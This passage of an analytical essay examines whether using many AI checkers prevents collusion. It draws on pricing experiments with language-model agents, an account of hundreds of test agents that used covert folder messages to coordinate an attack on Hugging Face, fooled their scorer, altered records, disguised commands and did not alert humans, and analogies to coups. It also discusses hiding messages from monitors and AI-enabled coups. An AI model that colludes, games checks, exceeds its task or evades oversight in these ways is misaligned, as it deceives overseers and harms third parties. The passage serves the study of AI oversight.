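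The AI critics and proposers that Drexler describes are opponents in a weaker sense. If a critic gains a point for each flaw it finds and the proposer loses one, they have opposite aims within the task. They may still share an interest in something outside it, such as avoiding replacement, and the table applies to them on that matter.

Cannell mainly answered that the table's third outcome doesn't exist in the long run. If the AIs lose, humanity keeps the universe, so there is always a winner. That makes it a game with three players whose payoffs always add up to the same total. He thought humanity and one AI were as likely, in advance, to ally as the two AIs were.

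But a constant total doesn't protect humanity when there are three players. If each has a one-third chance of winning alone, any two can raise their chances to one half each by eliminating the third. Two of the three possible alliances include humanity, which is better than Yudkowsky's forecast but far from safe. This reasoning also assumes that an AI would find people as useful and reliable as another AI, which Yudkowsky rejects in his fourth premise. He added that if people understood an AI well enough to make a deal with it, they could negotiate with a single AI and wouldn't need twenty.

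Even a temporary alliance can be enough, because it only has to last until people lose control. The prospect of a later fight among the members could still deter a weak one, as in the model of juntas, where some officers don't join a purge because they would be next. Suppose an AI values controlling the universe at 1 and its situation under human control at v. It should join if its chance of eventually winning is greater than v. If it expects people to delete it soon, v is close to 0 and even a 5% chance of winning is enough. If people give it more of what it wants, it has more to lose by joining.

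Cannell was more hopeful because he expected some of the twenty to share at least part of humanity's values. These systems could find one another, perhaps with cryptographic proofs of what they want, and form the strongest coalition. If two of them wanted to preserve people, but one wanted to remove people's pleasure and the other wanted to increase it, they might compromise by preserving people as they are. This works because the two errors are opposite. If similar training has given the systems the same error, a compromise between them will keep it. Cannell put little weight on people staying in charge and using AI systems as services, which is the outcome Drexler wants.

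### Rivals that talk mostly to one another

AI systems can also compete fiercely with one another without helping people. *Cooperation with and between AGIs* (2022) responds to *Gaming the Future*, a Foresight Institute book that expects a variety of AIs to reproduce the checks and balances of the US constitution. The paper grants that the AIs might keep one another in check, but warns that they might act towards humans like an unchecked government.

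The post with the three suspects gives a reason for this that doesn't require superhuman prediction. In its example, a tribe tries to play two rival colonial powers against each other, and its leader secretly offers to help one trap the other. But the two powers meet far more often than either meets the tribe. One hints at the offer to win an advantage in another dispute, the other makes a better offer, and they end up dividing the territory between them. They never come to trust each other, but their frequent meetings give them many more chances to bargain.

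One reader replied that real colonisers competed much more than they cooperated, and that indigenous peoples often chose sides. The reader argued that in North America the Cherokee fared much better than the Pequot or the Susquehannock, probably in part because of their choice of allies. The post's author asked how often such strategies left the colonised better off. The reader had claimed only that outcomes varied, not that these strategies generally helped.

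Another reply disputed the idea that AI systems have time to negotiate like diplomats. Engineers often build software as services that receive a short request, answer it and keep no memory of it. A system that spends a few milliseconds on a hospital treatment plan and then turns to the safety of a building has no information about who sent the request or whether anyone is watching. This design resembles Drexler's single-move condition, but it gives no protection against collusion where companies let AI systems keep memories and exchange messages for days.

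The argument about bargaining therefore depends on who controls communication. Colonial powers could meet whenever they liked, but a designer can decide which AI systems may communicate. The post objects that the systems could hide messages in ordinary text, for example through slightly odd phrasing. If the designer uses another AI to look for these messages, the first one it reads might persuade it to join the plot. Ownership may be another barrier to collusion. Another forum user pointed out that companies have good reason to inspect their own AI systems but little reason to let a rival's system inspect them, which would make it harder for the systems to verify one another's promises.

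### Two systems or a large ensemble

An AI researcher known as davidad takes a position between Drexler's and Yudkowsky's. His post *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI* is an early draft, since largely replaced, of a plan for using powerful AI without having to trust it. In the questions and answers below the post, he finds Drexler's case convincing but thinks it requires careful design and large ensembles. He sides with Yudkowsky on cases where two systems face each other without constraints, such as AI safety via debate, in which two systems argue before a human judge. He thinks the probability of collusion in such cases approaches 1 as the systems become more capable.

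If AI systems decide independently and each is 99% likely to join in collusion, two will both join 98% of the time, while a hundred will all join only 37% of the time. But if greater capability raises each system's probability to 99.99%, all hundred will join 99% of the time. A large ensemble therefore helps only if its design keeps some systems from becoming almost certain to join and prevents a common cause from determining what they all do.

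*Peer Oversight in Collective Decision Making* (2026) offers a more exact way to design an ensemble, by dividing control over a decision among AI agents so that they oversee one another. Twofold oversight protects against one rogue agent, and in general (k + 1)-fold oversight protects against k agents that collude. In this design, the number of agents matters less than what each of them controls. In an example with factories that discharge pollutants into lakes, two agents are enough for twofold oversight if the designer divides the factories between them correctly.

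The guarantee holds only if no more than k agents collude. If both agents in the factory example run the same model and that model goes wrong, both agents go rogue and no other agent is left to stop them.

Davidad would also give some AI systems jobs in which collusion can achieve very little. A system might suggest where a mathematical search should look next, while an ordinary algorithm checks every result. Bad suggestions would slow the search but could not make it accept a false answer, even if every system making suggestions colluded.

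## What experiments with AI agents show as their number rises

Most experiments on collusion among AI agents have the agents set prices in a simulated market. Economists can calculate what sellers in that market would charge if they competed and if they acted as one, so a price above the competitive level is a sign of collusion even when nobody understands how the agents reached it.

### From simple learners to language models

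In 2020 Emilio Calvano and colleagues tested Q-learning programs, which keep a table of how profitable each price has been in each situation and gradually settle on the most profitable ones. The programs could not communicate and nobody told them to cooperate, but they learned to keep prices high by retaliating against price cuts. Prices stayed high when the researchers increased the number of firms from two to three and four.

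These programs become impractical in larger markets because the table grows too fast. If each seller can choose among 20 prices and remembers one round, the table has to cover 400 situations with two sellers, 160,000 with four and 3.2 million with five. Language models avoid this problem because they can reason about a market they have never seen. Sara Fish and colleagues found in 2025 that language models also collude, under many different wordings of their instructions.

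In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) tested how collusion depends on the number of sellers. Their agents all ran the same openly available reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B. In each round, every agent set a price for a product that cost $1 to supply. It could see its own sales and profits, its rivals' prices for up to 100 past rounds, and the plan it had written in the previous round, but not the formula for demand. The researchers told each agent to maximise long-run profit with a discount factor of 0.95.

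Each run lasted up to 1,000 rounds but ended early if all the prices stayed within 5% of the lowest one for 100 rounds in a row. When prices are high, Keppo and colleagues treat this as the start of sustained collusion. They did ten runs with each number of sellers. The last two columns of the table follow from their demand formula.

| Sellers | Average rounds until prices converged | Average price | Competitive price | Price that maximises joint profit |
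|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 195 | $1.80 | $1.47 | $1.92 |
| 3 | 208 | $2.00 | $1.37 | $2.00 |
| 4 | 542 | $1.63 | $1.33 | $2.05 |
| 5 | Never | $1.51 | $1.31 | $2.10 |

Prices took longer to converge with more sellers, and with five they did not converge in any run. But three sellers charged more than two did, and reached the price that was best for them as a group. Neither standard cartel theory nor most experiments with people would lead one to expect this.

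In the experiment by Keppo and colleagues, two sellers charged 22% more than the competitive price for a market of their size, three charged 46% more, four 23% and five 15%. The figure for five understates their prices because it uses the lowest price in the final round. Five sellers failed to settle on a common price, but they still did not compete fully. Keppo and colleagues compared every price with $1.47, the competitive price for two sellers. That comparison makes five sellers look almost competitive, at only 3% above the benchmark, because it ignores that the competitive price falls as more sellers enter.

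Convergence is also an imperfect measure of collusion. Pairs of agents told to care only about the current round also converged, after 159 rounds, but at the competitive price. The test is also harder for larger groups to pass, because one stray price from any seller restarts the count. If each seller strays in 0.5% of rounds, two sellers have a 37% chance of getting through 100 rounds without a stray price, and five have an 8% chance. None of the ten runs with five sellers converged, but so few runs are compatible with a true convergence rate of up to about 26%.

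The five sellers likely did worse because they had trouble finding a price and trusting one another to keep to it. Impatience doesn't explain the result. Under this demand formula, five sellers who answered any price cut with permanent competition could sustain even the $2.10 price with a discount factor of about 0.62, far below the 0.95 in their instructions.

The agents' written reasons fit this explanation. Agents in pairs often mentioned avoiding a price war. With three sellers, an agent justified charging $2.00 by noting that its competitors did the same. With four, agents wrote about testing how high they could go, and their prices kept moving between $1.55 and $1.65 even after they had settled. With five, they wrote about the risk of rivals undercutting them. These reasons are weaker evidence than the prices, because the quotations come from individual runs and, as Keppo and colleagues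 warn, may not reflect how the model chose its prices.

### Which differences between agents matter

Keppo and colleagues also tested pairs of agents that differed from each other. Two identical patient agents had reached a price of $1.80, compared with a competitive price of $1.47.

| Pair | Average price | Rounds until prices converged |
|---|---|---|
| One patient agent, one that cared only about the current round | $1.62 | 141 |
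| One agent that saw its rival's past prices, one that did not | $1.58 | 151 |
| Language model and Q-learning program that kept learning | $1.58 | Never |
| Language model and Q-learning program that had stopped learning | $1.51 | Never |
| Larger and smaller language model | $1.78 | 458 |

Differences in aims and information lowered prices considerably, which supports Drexler's advice to vary what AI systems know and what they are trying to achieve. A difference in size hardly mattered. The larger model had 32 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) and the smaller one had 14 billion. In the run that Keppo and colleagues describe in detail, the larger model kept its price fairly steady and the smaller one gradually learned to follow it. The size difference may have helped them collude by making one of them the leader.

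The language model tried to signal cooperation to the Q-learning programs by holding its price steady, but they did not respond. This may have more to do with an unresponsive partner than with diversity. One of the programs had stopped learning before it met the language model, so no signal could have changed its strategy. The two language models of different sizes came from the same family, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when sellers use models from different companies.

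With a newer model, GPT-5-mini, mixing agents did less to protect buyers. Pairs of identical, patient agents charged $2.31, well above the $1.92 that would have earned them the most. By the demand formula, they earned only about 7% more than they would have by competing. Prices fell to $2.00 when one agent cared only about the current round and to $2.09 when one could not see its rival's past prices. Both prices were still higher than what identical pairs of the older model charged. Keppo and colleagues ran each of these conditions only five times and did not test GPT-5-mini in groups of more than two.

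A simple instruction to avoid collusion worked much better. Patient pairs of GPT-5-mini that received it charged $1.04, barely more than the product cost them. Firms that profit from high prices have little reason to give such an instruction, but someone building a team of AI checkers has a reason to. The result shows only that agents obey the instruction when it is their main guidance on collusion, not that they would still obey it if colluding were the only way to complete their task.

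### One seller who sets prices by hand

Some sellers may not use AI. Stephanie Assad and colleagues found in 2024 that pricing algorithms raised profit margins at German petrol stations only where all the local competitors had adopted them. Collina, Arunachaleswaran and Jagadeesan (2025) offer a theoretical explanation in *Breaking Algorithmic Collusion in Human-AI Ecosystems*. They show that a single person who stops using an AI agent and sets prices by hand can lower a collusive price, and that this works better in larger markets.

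In Collina and colleagues' model, N sellers choose prices between 0 and 1, the product costs nothing to supply, and the cheapest seller makes the whole sale. The AI agents begin with strategies that none of them could gain by abandoning. One seller then switches to a "no-regret" strategy, which in the long run earns about as much as the best single fixed price would have. This seller represents a person who tries things out and keeps doing what works.

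The sellers together earn at most 1 per round, so the one with the lowest profit earns at most 1/N. Since no seller could gain by departing from the original strategies, this seller still earns at most 1/N after the switch. With ten sellers, that is 0.1. But always charging 0.5 would earn 0.5 in every round in which all the others charged more. A no-regret seller would exploit this, so the others can all charge more than 0.5 in no more than a fifth of rounds. Applying the same reasoning to every possible price shows that the average market price can be at most

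(1 + ln N)/N,

where ln is the natural logarithm. The limit is 0.85 with two sellers, 0.52 with five, 0.33 with ten and 0.06 with a hundred. If the seller who switches has the median profit and not the lowest, the limit is less than twice as high.

The person only has to undercut the cartel for private gain, as in the price cartels described earlier, and doesn't have to report it or even know that it exists. If several people set prices by hand, the limit no longer depends on the number of AI agents or how they behave. With M such people, it is M/eᴹ⁻¹ (e is about 2.718), which is 0.74 for two people and 0.09 for five.

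When only one person switches, the price can still stay close to 1 in two cases. The first is when that person had the highest profit, because the other sellers may be holding one another to high prices by threats that don't apply to the top earner. The second is when the AI agents notice the switch and adopt new strategies that account for it. The second case may well become more important, since language models can read the price history and revise their plans every round, as Keppo and colleagues' agents did.

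Laboratory evidence on markets that mix people and algorithms is broadly consistent with the theory. Collina and colleagues cite two experiments in which prices rose as more sellers used AI agents, and another in which mixed markets sometimes had lower prices than markets with people alone.

### Groups with no reason to cheat

In a pricing game, sellers want to agree on a high price but can also gain by undercutting it. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026) studies groups in which agents gain only by agreeing. In each step, two agents meet at random and each chooses one of two words. Both gain 100 points if the words match and lose 50 if they don't. Each agent remembers its last five meetings and knows nothing about the rest of the group.

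Flint and colleagues tested four language models on eleven pairs of words. All the agents in a group used the same model. The researchers measured how likely each model was to choose each word after every possible history, then used these probabilities to simulate groups of up to many thousands of agents.

Nearly every group came to use a single word, and the larger the group, the easier it was to predict which word. GPT-4o had no initial preference between "White" and "African", but groups of three settled on "African" 60% of the time, groups of ten 72%, groups of a hundred 98% and groups of a thousand practically always. The size at which the result became certain ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words.

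Groups sometimes reversed their members' individual preference. A single agent running Llama 3.1 preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more settled on "gay". The threshold of six applies only to this model and this pair of words.

These agents were not colluding either, because agreement was their task and it harmed nobody who relied on them to act separately. Flint and colleagues use "misalignment" to mean a gap between what members prefer and what the group does, which they distinguish from a conflict with human values. Their result still weakens the earlier argument that a good test of one copy shows what all the others will do, because testing a Llama agent alone would have led to a wrong prediction about a group of six.

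The simulations also suggest that having many agents does little to prevent agreement when none of them gains by breaking it. The typical time to reach consensus grew only with the logarithm of group size, whereas the price-setting agents took almost three times as long with four sellers as with two. This may be partly because it is easier to agree on one of two words than on one of many prices. The result may also depend on what agents can see. Flint and colleagues cite other work in which language-model agents that knew the state of the whole group failed to agree once the group exceeded a certain size.

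### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, hundreds of AI agents cooperated during a test in which OpenAI intended each to work alone. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents to measure its models' hacking skills on a set of security tasks called ExploitGym. About 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

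In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe what happened, using more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 records of individual agents' actions and reasoning. They carried out the investigation for METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study the risks of AI. Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible by mistake. These agents looked for ways to get a passing score anyway by fooling the automated scorer, and most of those that joined the attack were trying to learn how the scorer worked.

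The number of agents probably helped the plot start, since a larger group is more likely to contain an instigator. One agent with an impossible task set up the main message board, and more than fifty others were using it within a few hours. Another agent had started a separate board about five hours earlier, so instigators were not especially rare in this case.

The group could also do things that a single agent could not. One agent sent about a tenth of all the work assignments while it was active, and many of the agents that received them passed work on to others. Some agents ran experiments that would probably ruin their own chances of completing their tasks, because the results would help the rest. Recruiters sought out agents with little budget left and pressured them to volunteer. The agents also duplicated work and got into conflicts, but this did not stop the attack.

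The share of agents that stayed out depends on which agents are counted. The 700 that took part were less than 4% of all the agents OpenAI launched, but most of the others never joined the message board and so had no known opportunity to refuse. About 500 of the 1,200 on the board did not take part, though some of them had stopped running before the attack began. The most informative figure comes from 533 agents that were active on the board during the main phase of the attack. Over 90% of them quickly joined the attack, so at most 53 stayed out. According to Wijk and colleagues, agents recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but joined because they thought it would be useful and were inclined to help their peers.

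Refusals were uncommon, and informing was rarer still. The technology newsletter Platformer reports that an automated search of the records found between three and six agents that briefly considered alerting a human, and it describes the group as having a "near-total aversion" to doing so. If none of the 1,200 agents alerted a human, each agent's chance of doing so must have been very low. If each had decided independently and had a 0.25% chance of informing, there would have been a 95% chance that at least one would inform.

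But the 1,200 agents' decisions were probably far from independent. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* attributes the attack mainly to an internal research model. In a short summary of the investigation, Greenblatt (2026) estimates that the other model involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, accounted for about 5% of the activity. For predicting who would inform, the agents may have been closer to two actors than to 1,200.

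Wijk and colleagues spent only six days at OpenAI, looked almost entirely at events from 7 to 13 July, and had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they say were often unreliable. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, but the researchers say that nothing removed was important to their conclusions, except where noted. Nobody repeated the events with fewer agents, so we can't tell how much the group's size mattered compared with the impossible tasks or the character of the main model.

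### Was it collusion?

Greenblatt writes that the agents "only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans". In one of the worst examples the investigators found, an agent submitted a harmful software change with a misleading description. The agents put much more effort into deceiving the scorer, which some tried to do by altering the records of what they had done. They don't seem to have thought of themselves as conspiring against OpenAI's staff.

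Under the definition given at the start, actors collude when they cooperate against someone who relies on them to act separately, whether or not they do so in secret. OpenAI relied on its agents to work alone so that their scores would show what each could do, but the agents worked together to obtain scores they had not earned. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes their actions as contrary to the goals of their tasks and says they communicated through unauthorised channels. OpenAI also used the scorer to learn what the agents had done, so deceiving it would have misled the people who relied on its results.

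A stronger objection is that the agents may not count as separate actors. If nearly all of them ran on the same model, the attack could be seen as one actor working in many places. But the agents had different tasks and budgets, and they had to find, persuade and direct one another. Some gave up their own chance of success for others, which no member of an ordinary cartel would do without payment. Calling this collusion among agents is reasonable, but the attack is poor evidence of how hundreds of distinct systems would behave.

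The case is also a weak test of Drexler's claim, because it met few of his conditions apart from large numbers. The plot didn't need all the agents, most were copies of one model, and they could communicate freely once they had found the board.

### Stakes, informers and large groups

The pricing experiments included at most five sellers, while a company may run thousands of agents at once. Flint and colleagues simulated groups of that size, but their agents had no plot to join and nothing to gain by leaving the group. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were a large group with a plot, but there was no smaller group to compare them with.

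None of these experiments gave an agent a realistic chance to inform on the others. The sellers had no authority to report to, faced no fine and could not earn a reward by confessing, so informers could not affect collusion as they do in human cartels. The stakes were also low. A simulated seller that lost a price war lost points, and OpenAI's agents were trying to pass a test. An AI system that expected its developer to shut it down or retrain it might take greater risks to collude, or be more cautious because another system could expose it.

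Researchers could test the claim about numbers more closely by having AI critics review plans, some of them dishonest, and giving each critic a simple way to alert a person. They could then compare groups of three, thirty and three hundred, first with a rule that any critic can block a plan and then with a rule that three approvals are enough. They would also need to compare copies of one model with models from different developers. Detecting a rise in successful collusion from 10% to 20% would take about 200 runs of each arrangement. Keppo and colleagues were limited to ten because a full run of their market took two to three days of computing.

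## How far the evidence from dictatorships applies to AI coalitions

The experiments on AI agents do not show whether a designer should use few checkers or many, so evidence from dictatorships would be useful if it applied to AI systems. In this comparison, the human overseer is the ruler, the AI systems with access to something valuable or authority over a decision are the inner circle, and collusion among them is the coup. The political scientists who studied purges and cabinets were writing about people, so applying their findings to AI systems requires several inferences, some much safer than others.

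Researchers can count coups and calculate how often they happen because everyone knows when one has succeeded, but AI systems that hide a flaw from their overseer succeed only as long as nobody notices. Evidence from dictatorships may help explain why plots fail, but it can't be used to estimate how likely AI systems are to succeed.

### How many systems a plot needs

A dictator rarely knows how many officers a coup would take, but an overseer can often work out how many AI systems would have to collude, because that depends on what each system can do. The number differs from task to task.

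Suppose a company gives ten AI agents full access to its servers, so that the quorum for deleting the backups is one. If each agent independently has a 1% chance of misusing its access, the chance that at least one does is about 10%, and with fifty agents it is about 39%. Here the company should keep the circle small, as dictators do, and for a stronger reason than the reader gave, because a rogue agent needs no allies.

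Suppose ten AI reviewers examine a dishonest proposal, and any one of them can stop it by speaking up. If each independently has a 90% chance of staying silent, the proposal gets through 35% of the time, compared with 81% for two reviewers and 0.5% for fifty.

Many real arrangements mix the two, because a designer may give reviewers full access to the files they review. The last column of the table shows the chance that either at least one reviewer misuses that access or all of them let the dishonest proposal through.

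| Systems | At least one misuses full access | All reviewers stay silent | Either, if every reviewer has full access |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2% | 81% | 81% |
| 10 | 10% | 35% | 41% |
| 23 | 21% | 9% | 28% |
| 50 | 39% | 0.5% | 40% |

At these odds, the safest number of reviewers with full access is 23, but that number would change with the odds. If the designer gives the reviewers read-only access, the only remaining risk is silence, and every extra reviewer reduces it.

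When agents need access, the designer can also raise the number that must act together to use it. If deleting the backups takes two of the ten agents instead of one, the chance that enough of them would do it falls from 10% to 0.4%. Cutting the number of agents from ten to two, each still able to act alone, would reduce it only to 2%. But requiring a second agent adds little protection if both run the same model and would go wrong together.

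Stealing data or sabotaging a shared program usually takes one system or a few, but hiding something that any honest system would reveal takes all of them. If a developer asks ten models to attempt a dangerous task and nine deliberately fail, the tenth exposes them by doing its best.

Access also spreads more easily among AI systems than among generals. In the attack on Hugging Face, Wijk and colleagues found that a single agent discovered how to run its own code on the company's machines and then helped coordinate the hundreds of agents that took part. A general who joins a plot brings only his own troops, but an AI system that finds a password can give it to all the others. An overseer who counts only the systems that were officially given access may therefore underestimate how many have it.

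### What keeps an AI system loyal

In selectorate theory, ministers stay loyal because the ruler pays them and a successor might drop them. AI systems aren't paid. Developers do use rewards in training, but these are signals for adjusting the system, which can't save or spend them. The designer relies instead on training to give the system a lasting disposition to do its job honestly. If training succeeds, the overseer doesn't have to keep paying for loyalty, and a plotter can't simply outbid the overseer. If it fails, there may be no payment that would help.

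AI designers can also use training to discourage collusion more directly than a dictator can. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* describes an experiment by Chica and colleagues (2024) with simple learning programs that set prices for competing platforms. Without intervention, the programs learned to collude. When the researchers added a penalty for charging more than the market average, collusion fell sharply, and a large enough penalty almost eliminated it. But the penalty worked because the researchers could see every price, and a designer can't penalise deception that nobody has noticed.

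Some AI systems may still have something to lose. An agent can't finish a long task if the overseer shuts it down, so the threat of replacement might keep it obedient, as it does a minister. But in selectorate theory, the threat works only if loyal supporters keep their places. In the simplified case with only private goods, a ruler with ten supporters from a selectorate of 1,000 needed to spend 10% of revenue on them. If each supporter instead had a 50% chance of losing their place every period, regardless of their loyalty or who ruled, future payments would matter much less to them, and the ruler would have to spend 55%.

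Developers regularly replace AI models, even those that behave well. Applied to AI, Bueno de Mesquita and Smith's theory suggests that a model that cared about avoiding replacement would gain little from staying loyal.

It is also unclear what an AI system loses when someone replaces it. Replacement might mean the end of one run, the arrival of a newer model, or further training that changes the system's aims. A dismissed minister loses his income and sometimes his life, but a system whose only aim is to complete its task loses nothing if a successor completes it. According to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026), the agent that created the main message board passed its accumulated work to a successor with more resources when its own computing budget was running out.

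Wijk and colleagues describe another agent that hesitated to sacrifice its own task to an experiment because it still had a very large budget. It went ahead after others urged it to, reasoning that its own prospects were probably close to worthless because it had already seen an answer obtained by cheating and believed the scorer would disqualify it for that. A minister who was sure the ruler was about to dismiss him might reason the same way. Such sacrifices are therefore weak evidence that AI systems care less about their own prospects than people do, and better evidence that those with poor prospects are easy to recruit.

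Punishment requires the offender to keep the same identity, which a disgraced minister does but an AI model may not. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* points out that a developer could slightly modify a model that had lost its privileges for colluding, then release it as a new model with a clean record.

A dictator's purge may provoke a coup before it takes effect, whereas an overseer can shut down every AI system at once, provided that the systems have not gained control of the machines they run on and that the overseer can manage without them. Managing without them gets harder as an organisation hands more of its work to AI.

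### Recruiting accomplices

A minister looking for allies has to sound out colleagues one at a time, and may die if he approaches the wrong one. AI systems that share training may be able to predict one another's answers without asking, and those that share a message channel can invite everyone at once. In the earlier recruitment model, inviting everyone in a large pool was dangerous because someone might inform, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face did it at almost no risk.

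Nobody had given these agents a way to communicate, but they all installed software from the same internal store, where users could see one another's activity. Agents noticed traces of one another there and began to leave messages by creating folders, which required only the permissions they needed to install software. Drexler's limits on communication are therefore harder to enforce than one would expect from a diagram of approved channels.

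Recruiters did not have to do much persuading. Wijk and colleagues used AI to classify the motives of 100 agents that joined the attack during the busiest hour, though they did not check the results carefully. Only about a quarter joined at least partly because another agent had assigned them to.

One agent recognised the activity as malicious and decided not to take part. In a palace coup, the plotters would have had to worry that someone who refused to join would report them. Here, the refusal meant losing one recruit among hundreds, and Platformer reports that only a few agents considered alerting a human and none did.

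Objections could still stop part of the attack when an agent asked for them. One agent found a way to send email from someone else's account and considered using it to ask the owner of a private dataset for access. It worried that this might count as manipulating a real person, so it asked the other agents to consent or veto. Ethical concerns then stopped the email plan. The same agents had continued the wider attack despite similar doubts, perhaps because nobody had a veto over it.

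Overseers can watch recruitment more closely than dictators can. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* recommends logging every message and action, auditing some of them at random, and adding whistleblower agents. Some of these agents would only look for hidden coordination, and would earn rewards only for finding it. A dictator's secret police have ambitions of their own and may join the coup. But whistleblower agents might make false accusations to earn rewards, and a system that has learned to collude by trial and error may have no internal representation of a plot to confess.

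Logs are also not fully reliable. Wijk and colleagues found that in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, agents had disguised some of the commands they ran, though only on a small scale. An overseer who uses AI agents to read the logs, as the investigators did, has to watch those agents too.

Another possible safeguard is to test AI systems with false invitations to collude. Suppose a system would gain 1 by joining a real plot and lose 9 by accepting a false invitation. It does better to refuse if more than one invitation in ten is false. A dictator could try this too, but ministers would remember the tests and warn their friends. An AI system with no memory of earlier tests can't learn from them, although a capable one may still recognise a test.

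### Rival armies and AI critics

Counterbalancing is the part of the political science that most resembles Drexler's proposal. Coups are less likely to succeed against rulers who keep rival armed forces, and *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* likewise recommends setting critics against proposers and monitors against the agents that carry out plans. In both cases, plotters have to win over or defeat actors whose job is to stop them.

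Adding a check may be easier for an AI designer than for a ruler. Unlike a palace guard, an AI critic can be limited to a veto, so it can block a plan but not carry one out. A new armed force can also provoke the officers it threatens, whereas AI systems may never learn that a designer has added a critic, particularly if each receives only the information it needs for its task.

But a guard can fight, while a critic without a formal veto can only report a flaw, which others may ignore. An army and a guard also compete for money, recruits and prestige all year, whereas a critic and a proposer may be opponents only within a task.

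A ruler who staffs the guard with relatives makes it less like the army, but a designer who builds the critic and the proposer from the same model makes them more alike. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* recommends using models from different developers and periodically replacing the overseeing systems, so that the systems they oversee can't adapt to them. It also advises against letting the team that trains agents for performance decide how much evidence of collusion is enough to trigger a penalty, which would be like a ruler letting the army choose the commander of the guard.

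The evidence on counterbalancing therefore gives some support for adding critics that differ from the systems they check and can block a plan but not carry it out, and none for adding more copies of the system under review.

### When AI replaces the people a coup needs

The political science of coups applies more directly to people who might use AI to seize power, as Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of Forethought, a research organisation, argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). They write that anyone who wants to seize a country today needs the cooperation of many people, such as soldiers and officials, who can refuse. Sufficiently advanced AI could do those people's work, so a very small group, or even one person, could carry out a coup, including in an established democracy. Davidson discusses the paper in an interview with Filan (2025), *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*.

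A head of state or military commander could take over by replacing staff with AI systems loyal only to that leader. People who run an AI company could secretly make its systems loyal to themselves, so that military robots pass their safety tests and later turn on the government that bought them. A few officials or executives could also keep the most capable AI to themselves and use it to plan, persuade, hack and develop weapons until they were strong enough to seize power.

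The simple probability model can illustrate how much protection a country could lose, though this calculation is not from the paper. Suppose a coup needs 100 people, each independently 90% likely to go along with it. The chance that they all do is about 0.003%. If AI replaces 95 of them, the chance that the remaining five all go along is 59%. If each person also has a 1% chance of giving the plot away, replacing the 95 reduces the chance of a leak from 63% to 5%.

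Singh's account of coups supports the same conclusion. The commander of machines built to obey one person would not need a broadcast to convince them that everyone else was joining, and would have less reason than the Soviet plotters of 1991 to doubt that orders would be obeyed.

One objection is that the plotter would have to trust the AI systems. A reader of the paper argued that attempting such a coup would make it easy for AI systems with aims of their own to seize power, because the plotter couldn't easily use people to control them during the attempt. If so, the plotter would be like a dictator whose inner circle consists entirely of AI systems. This risk might deter a cautious plotter, but the country would lose its government whether the plotter or the AI systems took power.

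AI can't replace the soldiers a coup needs until armed forces have automated enough of their work, and the plotters may need control of weapons as well as clever plans. By then, other people may also have AI they could use to uncover the plot or defend the government. Davidson and colleagues' concern about exclusive access is a partial answer to this, because the defenders would be much weaker if the plotters' AI were far ahead of theirs.

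The danger also complicates the comparison between an overseer and a ruler. Making every AI system obey its overseer prevents collusion against the overseer, but it also removes the chance that some systems will refuse to help if the overseer is the one plotting. *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* acknowledges that well-behaved AI is not enough for safety, because the people who deploy it may be malicious. Davidson and colleagues want developers to set and enforce rules against such misuse, which could include training systems to refuse to help with a coup. Openly refusing an illegal order is not collusion, because a system can do it alone and people can see the refusal.

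If one person can change the instructions of thousands of AI soldiers, those soldiers offer little of the protection that thousands of human soldiers do. Davidson and colleagues recommend that governments buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers and that developers share access to their most capable systems with several parties. Whether adding suppliers helps again depends on the quorum.

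Suppose each supplier of military AI independently has a 5% chance of having built a secret loyalty into its systems. With three suppliers, the chance that at least one has done so is 14%. If any one supplier's systems could seize the capital alone, buying from three makes the country less safe than buying from one. If a coup needs the systems of two suppliers, the chance that at least two have built in secret loyalties is 0.7%. If it needs all three, the chance is 1 in 8,000. Even then, the people the systems are secretly loyal to would have to agree on which of them should rule.
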